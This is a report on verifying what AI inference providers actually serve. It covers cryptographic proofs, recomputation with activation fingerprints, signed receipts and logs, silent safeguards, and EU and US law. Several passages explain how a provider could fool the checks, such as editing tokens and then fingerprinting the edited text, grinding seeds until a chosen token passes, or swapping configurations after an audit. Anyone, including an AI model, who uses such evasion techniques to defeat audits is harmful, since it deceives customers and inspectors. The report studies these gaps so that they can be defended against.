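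Even a complete proof shows only that an answer came from the committed configuration. If the configuration contains a hidden instruction, the proof confirms that the model received it. If the provider makes a separate commitment for each customer, it can give each one a different configuration and still produce valid proofs. Cryptographic proofs therefore need a public log as much as attestation does.

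Commercial products are at an early stage. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Attestable says its system is limited to a window of 16,000 tokens and to matrix multiplication in whole numbers, and it describes its speed figures as alpha results from a single GPU.

### Recomputing sampled answers

Recomputation takes much less computation than a full cryptographic proof, but it requires the weights, so only the provider or an evaluator it trusts can check a closed model. The provider keeps a record of each answer, and the evaluator picks some at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. If the evaluator rechecks one answer in 1,000 at four times the speed of generation,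 the extra computation is about 0.025% of that used to generate all the answers, not counting the prompts.

The record can include a fingerprint of the model's activations. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores the largest activations from the last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The paper reports detecting changed models, prompts and precision with no errors. But Karvonen and colleagues write that the method's single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization. An auditor who needs to detect quantization should first test the fingerprint on a quantized copy of the model.

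In Activation-DiFR, the proposed alternative, the provider multiplies the model's activations by a random matrix to compress them into a fingerprint of a few numbers. The evaluator does the same with the trusted copy's activations and measures the difference between the two fingerprints. This method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two output tokens, and its fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than those of earlier methods with similar accuracy.

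Fingerprints have a serious gap because they don't show that the model chose the words. Suppose the model recommends PostgreSQL and the provider changes that to MySQL. The provider can run the edited text through the genuine model and record a fingerprint that will match. The token-based version of the method closes this gap by checking each token against the random seed, as described in the previous section.

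But the provider must not be free to choose the seed. If "MySQL" has a probability of 27%, a provider that can try different seeds will need about four attempts on average to get it, and the result will pass the check. Sable avoids this by deriving the seed from a number the customer supplies.

Normal differences between machines limit how small a change the evaluator can detect. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two types of GPU as normal, they had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in one Qwen model. If the server's arithmetic is fully repeatable, the evaluator can require an exact match on the same hardware and software. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one way to achieve this, in which the server generates tokens as usual, checks them with repeatable arithmetic, and goes back to correct any that differ.

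Recomputation can reveal steering, an adapter or a hidden prompt, because each normally changes the activations or the tokens, but it works only for answers in the record. The provider should publish a hash of the record before it learns which answers the evaluator will pick, and customers need a way to confirm that their answers are included. The evaluator also has to read customers' prompts, and many contracts and privacy rules restrict that access.

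### What a provider can disclose

A provider that offers no technical proof can still tell customers how an answer was produced, most usefully in the response itself. Each response could include the name of the model that answered, the version of the surrounding configuration, and any fallback or safeguard that affected the answer. With this information, evaluators of Claude Fable 5 would not have had to search logs for fallbacks.

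Signed receipts are worth having even though they come from the party whose honesty is in question, which is why Song dismisses them. A provider that signs a false receipt has made a specific written claim that an employee, an inspector or a court could later show to be untrue.

Changelogs mainly cover launches and prices, and would be more useful if they covered the whole stack. Camargo suggests that providers sign each change to their serving rules and record it in a log that shows any tampering. An auditor whose monitor raised an alarm on 3 November could then look up what changed that day. Without such a log, the auditor has to ask the host, which may decline to explain.

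Forethought, a research organisation, argues that companies should take promises about the serving stack as seriously as promises about training. Its example is the original Fable 5 safeguard. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The safeguard operated outside the model and plausibly broke that commitment. Forethought proposes a "system spec" that would describe how the whole deployed system should behave. A company could also declare that its existing model spec applies to every deployment.

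Forethought also proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. The pledge should specify how prominently they must announce disclosed interventions, so that a passage deep in a system card would not be enough. Employees who discovered a breach would then have a clear reason to report it. Forethought admits that this protection is "rather weak" and wants third-party verification to follow.

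Unlike attestation, the pledge can cover things a measurement misses, such as a list of targeted accounts. But it only works if someone inside the company knows about the list and is willing to speak, and a change to a single account might involve only two or three people. Forethought also worries that once a company has built tools for hidden interventions, a government could press it to use them. A public pledge would give the company a reason to refuse, though probably not a legal one.

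Outside inspectors can look for anything the provider has pledged not to do. They should ask for a list of every conditional rule, with its trigger, its effect and the share of requests it changes. They could then rerun a random sample of logged requests with each rule switched off, which would directly measure the effect of a hidden safeguard. They should also hash the configuration they reviewed and compare the hash with that of the configuration in service. Otherwise the provider could replace the configuration unnoticed after they left.

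### Silent safeguards

A provider may have a good reason not to announce a safeguard each time it acts. As Anthropic argued for Fable 5, attackers can learn from a notice which wording to change. The argument is strongest when the information is very dangerous, attackers can easily test many prompts, and a mistaken trigger does little harm to an honest user.

This reason for silence applies only to individual requests. The provider can still announce prominently that the safeguard exists, which topics it covers, what it does to the answers, and how often it acts. It can also publish a salted hash of the classifier and its settings, and let an evaluator measure how often the classifier triggers by mistake. If the provider later widened the safeguard's scope, the hash would change and the change would appear in the log, though users still couldn't see the rule itself.

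Another compromise is a delayed notice, in which the provider tells a customer each month roughly how many of the customer's answers the safeguards changed. An honest customer would learn whether it had a problem, and an attacker would learn far less than from an immediate notice. An attacker with many accounts could still send a different prompt through each one and compare the totals, so the provider would have to report broad ranges rather than exact counts.

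None of this helps a user who has just received a poor answer and doesn't know why. A provider's silence about a safeguard is easier to defend when the safeguard leaves out dangerous detail than when it makes an answer wrong, because a user who gets a vague answer can look elsewhere, but one who gets subtly broken code may run it. Forethought's proposed pledge leaves unclear whether a safeguard counts as hidden if a company announces it in general but not in each response. A company adopting the pledge should specify whether it does.

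### What the law requires

None of the laws described here clearly requires a provider to name the model behind each answer, but several restrict what the provider may change or claim.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it does not require them to name the model. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A safeguard that weakens the model on certain topics is arguably such a limitation, but a general description of it would probably satisfy Article 53.

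Article 5 of the same act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Camargo doubts that the ban covers a slight push towards a brand or viewpoint, which might do almost no harm to each person but a great deal in total. The article mentions harm to groups, so the total could matter, but a regulator would still have to prove the distortion and the harm.

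The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions (Article 27). The Act defines online platforms mainly as services that spread users' content to the public, so a chatbot that answers users privately does not obviously qualify. Camargo presents the rule as a model for future law on chatbots and does not claim that it already covers every hidden change.

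EU consumer law is more specific. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive covers changes to a digital service supplied over time, other than those needed to keep it in line with the contract. The company may make such changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. It must explain them clearly and not charge the consumer extra for them. If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer can usually cancel free of charge within 30 days. A hidden downgrade of a chatbot subscription could easily break these rules, but the consumer would have to detect it before seeking a remedy. The directive does not protect business customers. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, which would cover selling one model under another's name.

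In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. Substituting a cheaper model for the advertised one is a fairly clear example, but a paid preference for one brand is less clear. The commission's endorsement guides call for disclosing a commercial relationship that could affect how people judge a recommendation, but Camargo notes that the guides assume people can see the advertisement. In a chatbot, the payment might only change how often the model mentions a product.

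California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. It would probably not protect an employee who revealed that a model secretly favoured an advertiser, unless the conduct also broke the act. Forethought's idea of whistleblowing would therefore need wider protection.

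Business customers can ask for contracts that fix the model version, require notice before any change to the serving stack, and require each response to include a field naming the model and configuration. They can also ask for the right to run tests, since some providers' standard terms restrict benchmarking, and to have an independent inspector check the logs if those tests find a difference.
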